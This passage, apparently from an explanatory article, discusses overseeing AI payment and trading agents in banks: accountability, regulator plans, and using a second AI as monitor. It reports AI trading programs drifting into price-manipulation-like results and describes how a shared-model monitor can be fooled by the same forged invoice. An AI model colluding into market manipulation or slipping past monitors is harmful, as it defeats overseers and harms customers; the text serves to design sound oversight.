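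Outputs that look harmless individually can also cause problems in combination. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study that simulated trading by AI programs. Without communicating, the programs could gradually reach a result that amounted to price manipulation by repeatedly responding to one another's trades. A person approving each order might see nothing wrong, but someone monitoring the pattern of trades over several weeks would be much more likely to notice the problem.

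Supervising the whole process makes responsibility harder to trace. If an employee approves a bad payment, the bank knows whom to ask. But when one team sets the agent's limits, another monitors it and a supplier updates the model, each can reasonably argue that the failure happened elsewhere. The FCA has seen signs of this. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, and had no clear way to escalate risks or challenge decisions when risks emerged. Firms that tried to add governance afterwards were left with gaps in accountability.

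This is a serious objection to loose supervision, but it doesn't show that someone should approve every output. An employee who has 80 seconds to review each payment can be recorded as the approver but gives the bank very little protection. A fairer arrangement would name the person who chose each limit, the person who must respond to each alert and the manager who decided that the agent was ready. Unless those people also have enough information and time to do the work, naming them only settles in advance who will be blamed.

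Part of the responsibility may lie outside the bank. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Legal 500, the regulator plans to work with the industry and leading AI companies on a framework for establishing an agent's identity, what authority a customer has given it and who is accountable for its actions. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses could help banks estimate how often agents go wrong, because a near miss, such as an agent almost sending $50,000 to a criminal, doesn't appear as a loss in the accounts.

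### AI that monitors other AI

The Financial Stability Board accepts that AI agents may sometimes need to be monitored continuously or by AI. It adds that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

The savings could be very large. Suppose that 100 of the invoice agent's 10,000 daily payments are wrong. A second AI system checks them all and flags 80 of the wrong payments and 198 (2%) of the correct ones. Staff then review the 278 flagged payments at $6 each, which costs about $1,670. If they catch 60% of the errors they review, they stop 48 wrong payments. Reviewing all 10,000 payments would cost $60,000 and stop 60 wrong ones, assuming the reviewers stayed just as alert throughout.

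These figures depend on the second system making different mistakes from the first. If both use the same language model, a well-forged invoice might fool them both. Suppose criminals discover such a forgery, and it accounts for all 100 wrong payments one day. The monitor flags only ten of them, plus the usual 198 correct payments. Staff receive 208 alerts instead of 278 and catch six errors. They might easily assume that there were fewer alerts because fewer payments were wrong.

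A monitor is therefore more useful if it has information that the agent didn't use. It could compare the account number on an invoice with the one the supplier registered two years ago, which conventional software can do without AI. The bank should also test the monitor by planting errors, including new kinds of fraud, as it would with a human reviewer. Citigroup's 2022 error is a warning about automated sorting, because software hid most of the alerts about suspended orders from the monitoring team.

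What the monitor can do when it finds a problem also matters. If it can only send an alert, a fault at 2 a.m. may continue until someone is awake to respond. If it can approve payments that the agent isn't allowed to make alone, the bank has let one AI system remove the limits on another. It is safer to let the monitor pause payments but never release them, because a mistaken pause usually delays a payment by a few hours, while the whole sum may be lost if a payment is released by mistake.

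The Board's draft also recommends triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, if the share of flagged invoices doubled within an hour, the monitor could take away the agent's permission to send money but let it keep preparing payments. In the morning, an employee could compare a few of the queued payments with the original invoices before letting the agent pay anyone again.
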